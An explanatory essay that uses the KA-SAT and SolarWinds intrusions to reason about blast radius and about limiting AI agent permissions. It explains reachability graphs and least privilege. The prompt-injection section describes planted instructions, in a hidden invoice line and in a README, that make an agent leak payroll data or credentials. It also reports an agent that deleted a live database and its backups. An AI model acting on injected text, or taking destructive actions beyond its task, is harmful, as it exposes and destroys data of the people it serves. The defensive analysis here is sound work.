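# The blast radius of compromised command networks as a model for AI agent permissions

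## What blast radius means and how it is measured

In computer security, the blast radius of a component is everything that an attacker who takes it over can read, change or destroy before a new authorisation decision stops them. Blast radius matters most in a command network, the set of consoles, servers and credentials that let a few people send commands to many devices, accounts or programs. For example, a company's IT department may run a management console that can install software on every staff laptop, lock the laptop or erase it. An intruder on that console does not need to find a flaw in any laptop, because the laptops are designed to carry out the console's commands. In 2022, attackers used the KA-SAT satellite network's management systems in this way to disable modems.

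Companies now give comparable reach to AI agents, which are language models that choose and carry out actions through tools to complete a task. Past attacks on command networks are therefore a natural place to look for ways to limit agents. One important difference is that ordinary text can steer an agent but not a console.

Suppose an accounts clerk has an agent that reads her incoming mail, looks things up in the firm's shared files and sends routine replies. The mail and files sit in a cloud service that many firms use, and the firm's own separate area of that service is its tenant. The agent gets in with a credential, a secret such as a password, key or token that a system accepts as proof of authority. This agent's credential is a token, which the service issues for a stated set of permissions, often for a limited time. The token's scope is the actions and resources it permits, here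 reading mail, reading files and sending mail. If the token works even when the clerk has given the agent nothing to do, the agent has standing access.

Someone who steals the token immediately gets access to the mail and the shared files. What else they can reach depends on what the files contain. If a technician saved the management console's password in a spreadsheet there, the thief can use it to get into the console and, from there, reach every laptop in the firm, even though the token's scope doesn't include laptops.

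### Reach on a graph

A directed graph makes this exact. Draw a node for every account, machine and tool, and an arrow from u to v wherever whoever controls u can command v or obtain v's credentials. R(v) is the set of nodes that an attacker can reach from v by following arrows, counting v itself. Give each node a value, in money, records or simply devices, and let D(v) be the sum of the values in R(v). If p(v) is the chance that an attacker breaks in at v during a year, then

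expected yearly loss = Σ p(v) · D(v), summed over the possible points of entry.

The sum is a little too high because it counts a node twice when two break-ins in the same year both reach it. The error is slight when the probabilities are small.

*Heat-ray* (Dunagan, Zheng and Simon, 2009) applied a graph of this kind to an organisation with several hundred thousand users and machines. The nodes were machines, accounts and security groups (lists of accounts that share permissions), and an arrow meant that one node could control another. When Alice logs in to her desktop, the desktop keeps a ticket that lets it act for her, so an arrow runs from the desktop to her account, and further arrows run from her account to every machine she administers. An intruder on the desktop can use the ticket to get into those machines, collect the tickets of anyone who has logged in there, and repeat the process.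 Dunagan and colleagues called this an identity snowball attack. They found that an attacker could start from almost any machine and reach many others. Most of the individual permissions had been reasonable, but nobody had a tool for working out their combined effect.

Their program searched for small sets of arrows whose removal would cut reach the most, and proposed these removals to an administrator. It learned from the administrator's refusals which changes would get in the way of people's work. With a few hours of an administrator's time, it found changes that cut by 96% the number of machines from which a snowball could reach a large fraction of the organisation. This figure is based on paths in a graph. The researchers could not measure a fall in real attacks because, in 2009, they knew of no such attack on a large company's internal network.

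An attacker could get through any path, but some paths are much harder than others. Tyagi and Murugesan, who work for the security vendor ColorTokens, therefore assign probabilities to the connections between machines in *Measuring Ransomware Lateral Movement Susceptibility via Privilege-Weighted Adjacency Matrix Exponentiation* (2025). Each network service s gets a "pivot potential" π(s) between 0 and 1, high for remote login and low for a database port. If several services connect two machines, the chance that at least one lets the attacker move on is 1 − Π(1 − π(s)). The method multiplies the chances along a path, combines alternative paths by the same formula, and averages over all pairs of machines. The result is the share of the network that an attacker who starts at a random machine can expect to hold after a given number of hops. Plain reachability gives an upper bound on this share.

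The formula treats alternative routes as independent, but routes that rely on the same stolen password are not. If two independent routes each work half the time, the chance that at least one works is 75%. If both depend on one password, they succeed or fail together, and the chance is 50%. Tyagi and Murugesan acknowledge the problem and offer the best single route as a lower bound. But the same password probably also opens routes to many other machines, which would then be compromised together, and an average over pairs does not capture that.

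The cruder count of everything reachable can be useful for deciding what to fix first. *Coding Agents Aren't Enough!* (2026), a test of AI systems on security questions about a live corporate cloud, notes that underestimating blast radius is worse than overestimating it, because an underestimate lowers the priority of the asset that matters most.

### One console or ten

Suppose a firm runs 1,000 devices from one console, and an attacker has a 1% chance of taking over that console in any year. The firm could instead run ten consoles with 100 devices each, where each console has an independent 1% chance of being taken over. If every device counts equally, the expected loss is 10 devices a year either way (0.01 × 1,000 with one console and 10 × 0.01 × 100 with ten).

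Dividing 1,000 devices equally among ten independent consoles, instead of controlling them all from one, reduces the spread of losses. If each console has a 1% chance of being compromised in a year, the single console loses either no devices or all 1,000, with a standard deviation of 1,000 × √(0.01 × 0.99), or about 99. With ten consoles the variances add, and the standard deviation is 100 × √(10 × 0.01 × 0.99), or about 31. However, the chance of at least one incident in a year rises from 1% to 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 9.6%.

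Whether that is a good trade depends on how harm grows with the number of devices lost. A hospital that loses 100 of its 1,000 devices can move patients and borrow equipment from the next ward, but it can do neither if it loses all 1,000. If harm grows with the square of the number lost in a year, the expected harm with a single console is about nine times that with ten. If harm is proportional to the number lost, the firm has no reason to pay for nine more consoles.

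The gain depends on the consoles being compromised independently. If all ten share one administrator password, with its own 1% chance of theft, the firm is worse off than with a single console, because it keeps the ten small risks and adds back the large one. This is a common-cause failure, in which one flaw or event defeats several compartments at once because they share something. A compartment is a part of a system whose compromise gives no authority over the other parts, so consoles that share a password were never compartments. Weaker links also reduce the gain. If the compromises of any two consoles have a correlation of only 0.1, the standard deviation rises from 31 to 43.

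| Arrangement | Expected devices lost per year | Standard deviation | Chance of any incident | Chance of losing 500 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One console, 1% | 10 | 99 | 1% | 1% |
| Ten independent consoles, 1% each | 10 | 31 | 9.6% | about 1 in 40 million |
| Ten consoles, 1% each, with a shared password, 1% | 20 | 103 | 10.5% | 1% |
| Ten independent consoles, 5% each | 50 | 69 | 40% | about 1 in 16,000 |

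Dunagan and colleagues describe administrators' scripts that logged in to every machine with one powerful account to upgrade software or run an audit. Each login left that account's ticket on the machine, so an intruder on any one machine could take over all the others. The fix was to have the script create a temporary local account on each machine, do the work from that account and then delete it. For one existing script, this took fewer than 20 lines of new code. Other shared weaknesses are harder to remove. They include the same unpatched software on every console, a single company supplying all the logins and, for agents, the same language model, since text that misleads one agent may well mislead the rest.

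The last row of the table shows the risk of dividing devices among more consoles than a security team can watch well. A team that can protect one console may struggle with ten. If the yearly chance of compromise for each console rises to 5%, the firm loses five times as many devices on average and has an incident in two years out of five. Even so, it is far less likely to lose half its devices at once than a firm with one well-watched console. Which is worse depends again on how harm grows with the number of devices lost, which the firm has to judge without a formula.

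### Least privilege and the confused deputy

Dividing consoles reduces the number of things each one can reach. The principle of least privilege also does this, by giving every program and user only the privileges the job requires. Saltzer and Schroeder included it among the design principles in their 1975 paper, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, because it limits the damage from an accident or error and leaves fewer programs to audit when someone misuses a privilege. On the graph, least privilege means deleting every arrow that the work does not need. Governments still give this advice. *Critical Controls*, guidance from New Zealand's cyber security agency, NCSC NZ, recommends the principle because it limits what an attacker can do with a compromised account.

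The clerk's agent shows a limit of least privilege. It needs to read mail, read files and send mail, so the principle allows all three, which together are enough to email the payroll to a stranger. A central point of *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) is that an agent allowed to read confidential documents and send external email can leak the documents without breaking any single rule. Muruaga proposes a list of forbidden combinations, which a system outside the model checks against everything the agent has already done in the session.

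Muruaga also formally defines blast radius for agents that delegate work to other agents. An agent's maximal blast radius is the set of resources in its scope whose risk scores each individually fit within the remaining risk budget. Each delegation can only narrow the scope and reduce the budget, so no sub-agent's blast radius exceeds that of the agent above it. The proof assumes that the attacker cannot tamper with the system that tracks scope and budget. The definition also counts only resources named in the scope, so it would miss the console password in the clerk's spreadsheet.

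A different problem arises when a program has more authority than the person using it. In *The Confused Deputy* (1988), Hardy tells what he calls a nearly true story from Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. A compiler had permission to write to its home directory, which held both its usage statistics and the company's billing file. Users could name any file to receive debugging output, and one named the billing file. The operating system confirmed that the compiler had permission to write there and let it overwrite the billing data.

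The compiler's code was not faulty. Hardy's diagnosis was that the compiler had authority from two sources, the user who ran it and the company that installed it, and could not specify which one it was using for a given file. A confused deputy is a program that someone tricks into using its own authority on their behalf. Tymshare's engineers first added a command for switching between the two authorities, but soon met applications that needed more than two. Hardy preferred capabilities, which Saltzer and Schroeder define as unforgeable tickets that prove the right to use a particular object. A user who wants output in a file hands over a ticket for it instead of typing its name, so a user without a ticket for the billing file cannot direct output there.

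The same fault occurs in office software. *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (Goel, 2026) describes an assistant that uses a company's own credentials to serve developers across the company. A developer who has no right to open a code repository can ask the assistant to fetch it. One remedy the paper lists is to give the agent a token with only the requester's rights, an idea similar to Hardy's ticket.

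### Prompt injection

Hardy's compiler accepted instructions through a few fixed inputs, such as the name of an output file, and a programmer could in principle have checked them all. An agent has no such short list, because a language model receives its instructions and the material it works on as one stream of text. Shi, Du and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a survey of agent security research, identify this mixing as the source of prompt injection, in which text an agent reads makes it follow someone else's instructions. A supplier's invoice might include, in white letters on a white page, a request to forward the payroll file to an outside address. If the clerk's agent complies, it uses permissions it properly holds. Shi and colleagues observe that the same permission to read mail lets an agent summarise meeting notes or collect password-reset links.

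Hardy's remedy helps less here than it did at Tymshare. The clerk gave the agent its tickets for both the payroll file and outgoing mail, so it has no second authority to separate from hers. The agent's error was to mistake the supplier's words for the clerk's.

Goel traces such an attack through a coding agent. The attacker plants suggested commands in a README, the text file that explains a software project, and the agent runs them as part of its analysis. The commands have access to any credentials in the agent's environment, which security engineers call ambient authority, and send them to the attacker. In a small experiment with GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model that newer ones have since surpassed, Goel ran each of four scenarios ten times without defences. The agent behaved unsafely in nine of ten runs when a repository file contained injected instructions, and in all ten when secrets were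 in its environment. Ten runs of a hand-built test are weak evidence of how often agents fail in ordinary use, but they show that the attack doesn't need a software bug.

Prompt injection adds arrows to the graph, because anyone who can put text where an agent will read it has some chance of commanding the agent. Anyone who can email the clerk's agent therefore has an arrow to it, and through it to everything the agent can reach. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (Parisel, 2026) builds a graph on this basis. Two agents "meet" if one can write to a place that the other reads, or if they can exchange messages. The paper treats influence as running both ways along a message channel, even when one agent only gives orders and the other only obeys, because the reply may contain an injection.

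A meeting becomes an arrow only if the two agents' permissions span enough of the organisation. Parisel scores the span between two actions as F × 2^−(2d+1), where d is the depth in the company's hierarchy of the smallest unit that contains both resources, and F ranges from 1 to 2 depending on the sensitivity of the data. For resources in two different departments, that unit is the whole company (d = 0), so the score is at least 0.5. Two folders in the same department (d = 1) score between 0.125 and 0.25. Parisel also calls this score a blast radius, though it measures how far apart two resources are, whereas R(v) measures how much lies within reach. He presents the graph as a map of exposure and does not claim that each arrow gives real command. That caution seems right, because an injection that works nine times in ten against one agent may hardly ever work against another.

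If the model cannot reliably tell whose instructions it is reading, something else has to limit what it can do. Muruaga would use permissions to do this. An agent with no means of sending anything out cannot leak a document, whatever text it reads, provided that the permissions block every way out, including a web request that carries data in its address. Shi and colleagues think fixed permissions are not enough and want them to shrink as an agent reads less trustworthy material. They support this with a proof that no procedure can decide, for every possible agent, whether it will ever attempt a forbidden action. But the proof concerns prediction, and a mail server can block mail leaving the firm without predicting what the agent will try. The better argument for changing permissions is that the clerk's agent needs to send mail on some tasks and not on others, which is why several systems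 now issue permissions task by task.

### What an attacker can reach, what they attack and what anyone can undo

People use "blast radius" for at least three quantities. In the earlier example of the console with 1,000 laptops, an intruder can reach all 1,000 and erases 400 before someone cuts the connection, and the IT department rebuilds 350 of those from backups. People might report the blast radius as the 1,000 laptops the intruder could reach, the 400 erased or the 50 not rebuilt. R(v) is the first of these, and the only one the firm can work out before an attack. The number erased depends on the intruder's aims and the speed of the defenders, so a firm that uses it as its measure after a lucky escape will underestimate its risk.

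Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, reports a case in which all three came close together. In spring 2026 a practitioner described how an agent had deleted a company's live database in nine seconds. The backups were also unrecoverable, because the same credentials opened both the database and the backup store. Nobody has audited the practitioner's account, but any firm can check for the same weakness by testing whether its agent's credentials open the backups. Nine seconds is also too little time for a person to notice and step in. A human intruder may take hours to attack what is within reach, which gives defenders time to respond, but an agent can do it before anyone has read the first alert.

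How much damage can be undone depends on the action as well as on the backups. Shi and colleagues score irreversibility separately from the spread of damage, rating sent emails and deleted logs highest and repeatable reads lowest. The low score for reads is right for the system, which is left unchanged, but it understates the harm if the data leaks. Jarmak points out that anything an agent can read may leave through its output. Backups cannot make a leaked payroll file confidential again. Shi and colleagues account for this risk in a separate confidentiality score, so a firm that looked only at reversibility would miss it.

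To limit the damage from deletion, Jarmak recommends that no credential an agent can reach be able to delete or rewrite backups or shorten the time the firm keeps them. This includes indirect routes, such as permission to edit access policies or a helper service that acts for anyone who asks.

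## The KA-SAT satellite network, 2022

KA-SAT is a satellite that supplies broadband to Europe and parts of the Middle East. On 24 February 2022, as Russian forces invaded Ukraine, attackers got into the network's management systems on the ground. They used these systems to disable tens of thousands of customers' modems without having to touch the satellite or break into each modem.

The American company Viasat had bought KA-SAT from the French operator Eutelsat in 2021, but Skylogic, a Eutelsat subsidiary in Italy, still ran the ground systems under a transition agreement. CyberScoop's *Satellite hack on eve of Ukraine war was a coordinated, multi-pronged assault* reports that the network then served between 110,000 and 120,000 modems. The article covers a joint talk that Viasat and the US National Security Agency (NSA) gave at the Black Hat security conference in August 2023.

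### From one login to tens of thousands of modems

Late in the afternoon of 23 February, someone tried to log in to a VPN appliance in Turin, which lets staff reach an internal network from outside. The first attempts failed, but hours later one credential worked. The VPN led to what Viasat's overview of 30 March 2022 calls the trusted management segment. From there the attackers moved to the segment that staff used to operate the network. Slowik's *Reviewing the 2022 KA-SAT Incident & Implications for Distributed Communication Environments* (2024), which draws on Viasat's later talks, adds that around midnight they reached servers that recorded which modems were online and another that transferred files to modems. The attackers could then identify modems to target and send a program to them.

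Vladimir Putin announced the invasion at 02:50 UTC. At 03:02 UTC Viasat detected a flood of traffic from modems in Ukraine, which made it hard for other modems to stay connected. The number of modems online began to fall slowly around the same time, then steeply at 04:15. Over the next 45 minutes, modems across much of Europe dropped off the network and did not try to rejoin. Viasat says the intruders had sent "legitimate, targeted management commands" to many modems at once. The commands overwrote key data in the modems' flash memory, which stores a device's software when the power is off. Viasat put the number of modems affected at tens of thousands in 2022 and at 40,000 to 45,000 in the 2023 talk.

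It is less clear how the attackers got through the VPN. Viasat attributed the breach to a misconfiguration in its overview, but its security chief, Mark Colaluca, said at Black Hat that the company still did not know how the attackers had first gained access. The Record's *NSA, Viasat say 2022 hack was two incidents* reports that he ruled out default passwords and a previously unknown software flaw, and that Viasat had considered whether an insider was involved. Slowik says the VPN required only a single factor to log in. That may be the misconfiguration, though Viasat has not confirmed it.

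### The AcidRain wiper

Viasat's phrase "legitimate commands" puzzled outside researchers, because an ordinary command should not wreck a modem. A day after the overview appeared, Guerrero-Saade and van Amerongen (2022) proposed in *AcidRain*, an analysis for the security company SentinelOne, that the attackers had used the management system to send out a wiper, a program that destroys data. Someone in Italy had uploaded their candidate, also called AcidRain, to a malware-scanning site on 15 March. It deletes files, tries every likely name for a storage device, overwrites or erases whatever it finds and then reboots the machine. The pattern it writes matched the one in the memory of a disabled KA-SAT modem.

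Viasat then told journalists that this was consistent with its own account, because a legitimate management command had run the destructive program. In both accounts, the attackers worked through the management segment and a wiper overwrote the flash memory.

The accounts differ on whether the attackers used the software update system. Guerrero-Saade and van Amerongen thought the attackers had abused the supply chain, while Viasat had no evidence that they had used its standard update processes. According to The Record's report on Colaluca's talk, however, the server that delivered the wiper also delivered software updates. Viasat's account and The Record's could both be true if the attackers used the update server to send a file outside the standard update processes.

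Viasat has not published the logs that would settle this, named the VPN product, or said how many modems were wiped in each country. BTW Media's *Viasat KA-SAT and the satellite outage that exposed wartime dependency* notes that outsiders also do not know whether the management system restricted commands sent to large numbers of modems or required separate approval for them, a gap that matters more for blast radius.

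### Why the modems obeyed

Ruben Santamarta, a security researcher in Spain, obtained one wiped modem and one working modem. His *VIASAT incident* (Reversemode, 2022) describes a function in the working modem's software that let the management server install and run any program without a check for a signature, the cryptographic proof that a particular party approved the program. Santamarta did not claim to have proved that the attackers used this function, but it fits Viasat's statement and how AcidRain was delivered.

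If the intruders did send the modems a program through the management server, the modems ran it because it came from that server, without checking what it would do. This design works as long as only the operator's engineers control the server. Once the intruders controlled it, the modems accepted their commands in the same way.

A signature check would have stopped AcidRain, provided that the intruders had not reached the machine holding the signing key. But a signature is only evidence of where a program came from, so it would not prevent the misuse of an erase command already built into a device, the danger raised by the mass wipe at Stryker in 2026.

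A limit on the number of modems would help in both cases. If the ground station had passed software commands to at most 500 modems an hour unless a second engineer approved more, the intruders could have disabled about 375 in the 45 minutes of steep decline. The limit would have to be enforced on a machine that the management server could not reconfigure, or the intruders could have raised it. It would also slow legitimate work, since sending an urgent repair to 40,000 modems would take 80 hours without the second engineer's approval.

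### What depended on the modems

The attack disabled most of the active modems in Ukraine, and Viasat counted several thousand affected customers there and tens of thousands elsewhere in Europe. US and European governments attributed the attack to Russia in May 2022. They believed it was meant to disrupt Ukrainian government and military communications.

The extent to which the attack disrupted Ukrainian military communications is disputed. In March 2022 Victor Zhora, a senior Ukrainian cybersecurity official, spoke of a "really huge loss in communications" at the start of the war. He later said in Zero Day's *Viasat Hack "Did Not" Have Huge Impact on Ukrainian Military Communications* that he had meant the loss of a backup. He said the armed forces relied mainly on land lines and could still coordinate. Critics replied that land lines do not reach soldiers at the front. The Carnegie Endowment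 considers an effect on front-line communications plausible but unconfirmed.

Euronews reported in *Satellite outage knocks out thousands of Enercon's wind turbines* (2022) that the outage cut off the German manufacturer's remote monitoring and control of 5,800 turbines in central Europe, with a total capacity of 11 gigawatts. The turbines kept generating in automatic mode. Grid operators could still control their output, according to Enercon's statement in Evwind's *Over 95 per cent of wind turbines back online*, but many wind farms had no backup link for maintenance staff.

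Colaluca said that Viasat had not known a large wind farm depended on the service. Viasat officials told Air Force Magazine in March 2022 that parts of the Ukrainian military had bought their connections through distributors, so the company could not necessarily tell who its customers were. In the graph's terms, Viasat could count the modems its management server could reach, but it could not work out D(v), the value of what an attacker would reach, because it did not know what the modems were for.

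### What held

The damage stayed within one partition, a section of the KA-SAT network that mainly served household broadband. The government and mobility customers (such as airlines) that Viasat managed directly on the same satellite kept their service.

A Viasat official told Air Force Magazine that the company's security controls around those customers had kept them safe. Viasat later told Valentino, writing in Aerospace America, that it used partitions partly to protect different groups of users. The company had an interest in making these claims, and it has published no evidence that the intruders tried to enter another partition and failed.

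Skylogic ran the consumer partition, so a credential for its VPN would not necessarily open the systems Viasat used to manage its direct customers. This separation was partly due to the terms of a sale. The transition agreement was due to end later in 2022, and Viasat planned to take over Skylogic's work. If Viasat had then put both groups of customers under one management system, it could have removed the boundary without anyone treating the change as a security decision.

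The attackers may also have left alone some systems they could have damaged. According to Air Force Magazine, the management network they entered also served other Eutelsat networks, but Viasat's accounts mention no damage there. Colaluca said the attackers had specific targets in mind. But they disabled tens of thousands of modems outside Ukraine, which suggests that they either could not select their targets precisely or did not care to. AcidRain was a generic program with no way to exclude government customers.

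Separate management is the most likely reason Viasat's direct customers were spared, since it would have protected them whatever the attackers wanted. But this is an inference from who managed each part of the network, and nobody outside the investigation knows whether the attackers tried to reach those customers and were blocked.

The partition also grouped customers largely by how they had bought the service, not by what they had at stake, so Ukrainian soldiers and wind farms were on the consumer side with households. On that side, the same management system could command modems in Ukraine and across much of Europe. Dividing the system by country would have kept a single break-in from reaching them all, as with the ten consoles in the earlier calculation, but only if each country's system had its own credentials and access route.

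### Repair through the same channel

Viasat restored some modems by sending them new software over the satellite link, the same channel that had carried the wiper. Many others could not connect to download the software, so they needed a technician's visit or had to be replaced. By 30 March 2022, Viasat had shipped nearly 30,000 new modems to distributors.

This helps explain two statements that seem to conflict. Viasat said the attack had not permanently damaged any modem, because new software could restore every one. Rob Joyce, then the NSA's director of cybersecurity, said in Gulf Today's *Russia downed satellite internet in Ukraine* (2022) that the modems "had to go back to the factory to be swapped out". The hardware was sound, but replacing the modem was still the practical fix for many customers.

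Santamarta's Reversemode analysis describes an emergency feature in the modems called "Lifeline", which could deliver new firmware to a group of modems at once when everything else had failed. But Lifeline was part of the modem's software, so a thorough wipe would have removed it too.

In a second attack, thousands of compromised modems flooded the servers that assign network addresses, at one point with more than 100,000 requests in five minutes. This made recovery harder because modems that lost their connection could not reconnect. Gregory Falco, a security researcher at Johns Hopkins University, told Valentino in 2022 that there was no empirical evidence for Viasat's account of hostile traffic from modems, but Viasat's engineers described the attack in detail the following year.

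They also described a more precise version, in which a device attached to one modem sent forged messages that led the address server to disconnect another modem. The server was a confused deputy, acting for a customer's device that had no right to disconnect anyone. When Viasat blocked one kind of message, the attackers switched to another. Slowik concludes from the differences in method that at least two teams were involved, possibly under the same command. The forged-message attack did not need the management segment, so better protection of the VPN alone would not have stopped it.

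The steep loss of modems lasted 45 minutes, but repairs took months. By 22 March, Enercon had reconnected 677 wind farms and 618 were still cut off, according to Windfair's *ENERCON regains control of more than 50% of captured turbines*. Enercon took until April to reconnect more than 95% of the affected turbines, by installing new satellite modems or switching wind farms to mobile networks. Nobody on KA-SAT's management network could disable the mobile links. Viasat moved the service to newly built infrastructure, since an operator that repairs modems through a compromised channel has to be sure that the intruders have left it.

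### The same design in an agent's tool

Many tools for AI agents work the way the modems probably did. Suppose the IT department in the clerk's firm has an agent that handles support requests and uses a tool to install software on staff laptops. The agent calls the tool with the name of a program and a list of laptops. The tool checks that the agent's token is valid, that its scope covers installing software and that the call is in the right format, then installs the program. A call to install a wiper on all 1,000 laptops would pass all three checks.

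Falco argued in Valentino's article that Viasat should have verified that every command was genuine, including commands from inside its own network. This could have helped at KA-SAT, where the intruder used someone else's login and a second factor might have exposed the impostor. It helps much less with prompt injection, because the call comes from the firm's own agent, with the agent's own token. The tool would have to reject the call based on its contents, for example by installing only programs on an approved list and on no more than ten laptops at a time.

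## SolarWinds, 2020

SolarWinds is a Texas company that sells software for managing computer networks. In 2020, hackers from Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service, the SVR, hid a backdoor, a program that gives an intruder remote access, in updates to the company's Orion software. Because the SVR altered the management software itself, it gained a possible way into the management servers of thousands of organisations, including US government departments, whereas the KA-SAT attackers took over one operator's management system.

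### What Orion did

Orion showed IT staff whether their servers, applications and network equipment were working, and let them change the equipment's settings from one place. To do this, the Orion server needed accounts on the machines it monitored. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) noted in *Advanced Persistent Threat Compromise of Government Agencies* (2020) that administrators commonly gave Orion "pervasive privileges" and that it typically used many highly privileged accounts.

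Orion needed such broad access only for some tasks. A read-only account is enough to check whether a server is running, but changing a router's settings requires write access. One powerful account is also less work to set up than a limited account for each kind of machine. A monitoring server, which staff may think of as a screen of charts, has arrows to much of the network on the graph.

### An update with a valid signature

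The attackers were inside SolarWinds' network as early as January 2019, according to the US Government Accountability Office's *Federal Response to SolarWinds and Microsoft Exchange Incidents* (2022). In October 2019 they practised inserting code into Orion, according to SolarWinds' *An Investigative Update of the Cyberattack*. They altered the program during the build, the automated step that turns source code into a finished product. The stored source code was unchanged, so an engineer who reread it would have found nothing wrong.

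The attackers began inserting the real backdoor in February 2020, and customers could download the altered updates from late March to early June. SolarWinds signed these updates with its own certificate, so the attackers did not have to steal its signing key. A signature check might have protected the KA-SAT modems, but it did not help here because the signatures were valid.

Customers' administrators downloaded the updates from SolarWinds' website and installed them, as the security company FireEye explained in *Highly Evasive Attacker Leverages SolarWinds Supply Chain* (2020). So a person approved each installation but saw only a standard Windows update package with a valid signature, and the approval confirmed where the file came from but not what it did.

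### Credentials inside each network

Once installed, the backdoor ran as part of Orion. It could copy and run files, turn off security services and restart the machine. The attackers used it to collect credentials and move to other machines. FireEye found that the credentials the attackers used to move around a network always differed from those they used to enter it, so closing the entry account would not have shut them out. Once they could log in like ordinary staff, they routinely removed their backdoors.

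On 13 December 2020, CISA's *Emergency Directive 21-01* ordered civilian federal agencies to disconnect the affected versions of Orion. It told them to treat every machine that Orion monitored as compromised, rebuild those machines and reset every credential that Orion had used or stored. Later guidance under the directive defined an affected network as one whose machines shared "a logical trust or any account credentials" with Orion. This definition is close to R(v), the reach of the Orion server, because it depends on the access the attackers could have used, whether or not anyone had found traces of them.

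### Forged identity tokens

Many organisations run an identity server, where staff log in once to use multiple cloud services. The server sends the cloud service a short signed message, called a SAML token, that states who the user is. The cloud service checks the signature and lets the user in.

An intruder with enough control over the organisation's own network can copy the private key that signs these messages, then use it on any computer to sign a forged message naming, for example, the finance director. The cloud service accepts the forged message. NSA's *Detecting Abuse of Authentication Mechanisms* (2020) warned that attackers with such a key could impersonate any user the system could authenticate. The intruder also needs no second factor, such as a code from a phone, because the identity server normally checks that and the intruder never contacts it. CISA's *Remediating Networks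 Affected by the SolarWinds and Active Directory/M365 Compromise* described how the SVR got past multi-factor authentication in this way.

On the graph, the signing key has an arrow to every account the identity server can authenticate. Resetting the finance director's password does not remove the arrow to the director's account, so the organisation has to replace the key.

The method dates to 2017 or earlier, according to a longer version of the NSA's warning quoted in Schneier on Security's *NSA on Authentication Hacks (Related to SolarWinds Breach)*. The NSA did not attribute it to a flaw in SAML or in the cloud services. The services were designed to trust the identity server, much as the modems accepted commands from their management server.

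A forged token can still leave signs. CISA advised defenders to look for tokens valid for 24 hours, since most organisations' tokens last one hour, and for tokens with no matching login at the identity server. Finding a missing login requires comparing the identity server's logs with the cloud service's, because the visit looks normal in the cloud service's log alone. Some Microsoft 365 subscriptions did not record all of the relevant access.

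The attackers also added their own credentials to applications that already had access to a victim's cloud data, which let them keep that access without impersonating a user. Thieves later used stolen vendor credentials to exploit the same kind of application access in the Salesloft Drift and ConnectWise incidents.

### From 18,000 customers to about 100

SolarWinds had more than 300,000 customers, and roughly 33,000 of them used Orion, according to a company filing reported by Krebs on Security (2020). Up to 18,000 Orion customers downloaded an altered update. In February 2021, Anne Neuberger, a deputy national security adviser, said the known victims were nine federal agencies and about 100 companies (White House, *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Jen Psaki*, 2021). That total is about 0.6% of 18,000.

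In May 2021, SolarWinds put the number of customers hacked through the backdoor at fewer than 100. The company had an interest in a low figure, but the White House count may also include victims who were not hacked through the backdoor. CISA found that the same attackers had got into some networks by guessing passwords, without using Orion.

The attackers' choices explain only part of the drop from 18,000. SolarWinds said its figure counted customers who downloaded the update, including some who never installed it and others who installed it on a server without internet access. It did not publish the size of either group.

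The attackers chose victims from the rest. FireEye worked out the selection procedure from the backdoor's code. After installation, the backdoor waited 12 to 14 days, then checked that the machine belonged to an organisation's network and that certain security tools were not running. It then looked up an internet address that contained the organisation's network name in coded form. Depending on the reply, it either shut down permanently or contacted a second server for instructions. Microsoft's *Deep dive into the Solorigate second-stage activation* (2021) reported that most of the infected machines examined had made the lookup and then shown no significant activity. It estimated that the attackers spent about a month choosing victims and preparing tools to use against them.

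The attackers designed those tools so that a defender could find one without discovering the backdoor. They prepared a different version for each machine, so finding one copy did little to help find the next. They also started each tool through a chain of ordinary Windows programs that concealed its connection to Orion. In June 2020 the attackers removed their code from SolarWinds' build system, and Microsoft suggested that by then they had enough targets.

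An attacker might stop at 100 victims because each additional one raises the risk of discovery. Suppose that each organisation attacked has an independent 1% chance of discovering the backdoor, and that one discovery exposes the whole campaign. The chance of staying hidden is then 0.99ⁿ for n victims, which is 37% for 100 victims, about 1 in 23,000 for 1,000, and practically zero for 18,000. The campaign did end through one victim, when FireEye, a company that investigates intrusions, found an intrusion in its own network and traced it to Orion.

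The small number of victims therefore reflects the SVR's aim of collecting information over a long period, not what the backdoor could have done. GAO concluded that the attackers' access would have allowed "far more destructive operations". An attacker seeking disruption could have sent a wiper to every infected server that had internet access, as happened to the modems at KA-SAT. An affected organisation would then have had minutes to respond, whereas the SVR stayed hidden for months.

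Even "about 100" is an uncertain measure of the harm. Neuberger said at the White House that the attackers had probably obtained any file or email on a compromised network, and that many of the companies were technology firms whose products could be used to reach further victims. The other organisations were also affected. Under CISA's later guidance, an agency whose backdoor had made only its initial lookup still had to prove this by forensic analysis, rebuild its Orion servers and reset every account those servers had used.

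### Blocking outbound connections

The backdoor could do little until it received commands from outside. Senator Ron Wyden asked CISA whether a firewall that stopped Orion servers from connecting to the internet would have defeated the backdoor. SolarWinds' chief executive had told Wyden's office that Orion did not need to contact unknown servers. In a letter of 3 June, CISA (2021) agreed that blocking all outgoing connections "would have neutralized the malware". The agency had seen victims whose firewalls blocked the backdoor's connection attempts and who suffered no further attack.

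Those cases are weaker evidence than they seem, because the attackers ignored more than 99% of the organisations that downloaded the update and might have ignored these as well. A better reason to believe CISA is that the backdoor had no commands to run unless it received a reply.

A firewall that blocked only Orion's direct connections might still have let the backdoor's first address lookup out, because servers usually send lookups through their organisation's own name server. The attackers would then have learned that they had reached that organisation, but the backdoor's next step, a web connection to the second server, would have failed.

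CISA also cautioned that the measure does not work against every kind of intrusion. The SVR's password guessing, for example, did not depend on Orion's connections. CISA added that some agencies may need connections that the measure would block. Security practitioners told SC Magazine that organisations would also have to manage many separate firewall policies. Someone has to find out which addresses each server needs and update the list whenever a supplier changes one.

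Cutting Orion off from outside traffic took a moderate amount of work. Staff could download updates on another machine and carry them across. An organisation that also monitored cloud systems needed more changes, because CISA's rules for rebuilding Orion called for a separate copy in each cloud and for the copy on the organisation's own premises to be isolated from outside traffic. CISA agreed with long-standing federal advice to block all unnecessary traffic, but told Wyden it would be impractical to dictate such settings to every agency.

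### Delayed and staged updates

Waiting some weeks to install each Orion update would not have kept the backdoor out, because almost nine months passed between the release of the altered updates and their exposure. A short trial on a test machine would also have missed it, since the backdoor waited two weeks before becoming active. On a test machine cut off from the internet, it would never have received an order.

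SolarWinds could have released the update to a small group of customers first. A random 180 of the 18,000 would have included, on average, about one of the 100 eventual victims. That victim would probably have noticed nothing for months, and the attackers could have left the whole group alone until the update reached everyone else. CISA knew of no system for spotting unusual network behaviour, at any government agency or company, that would have detected the attack.

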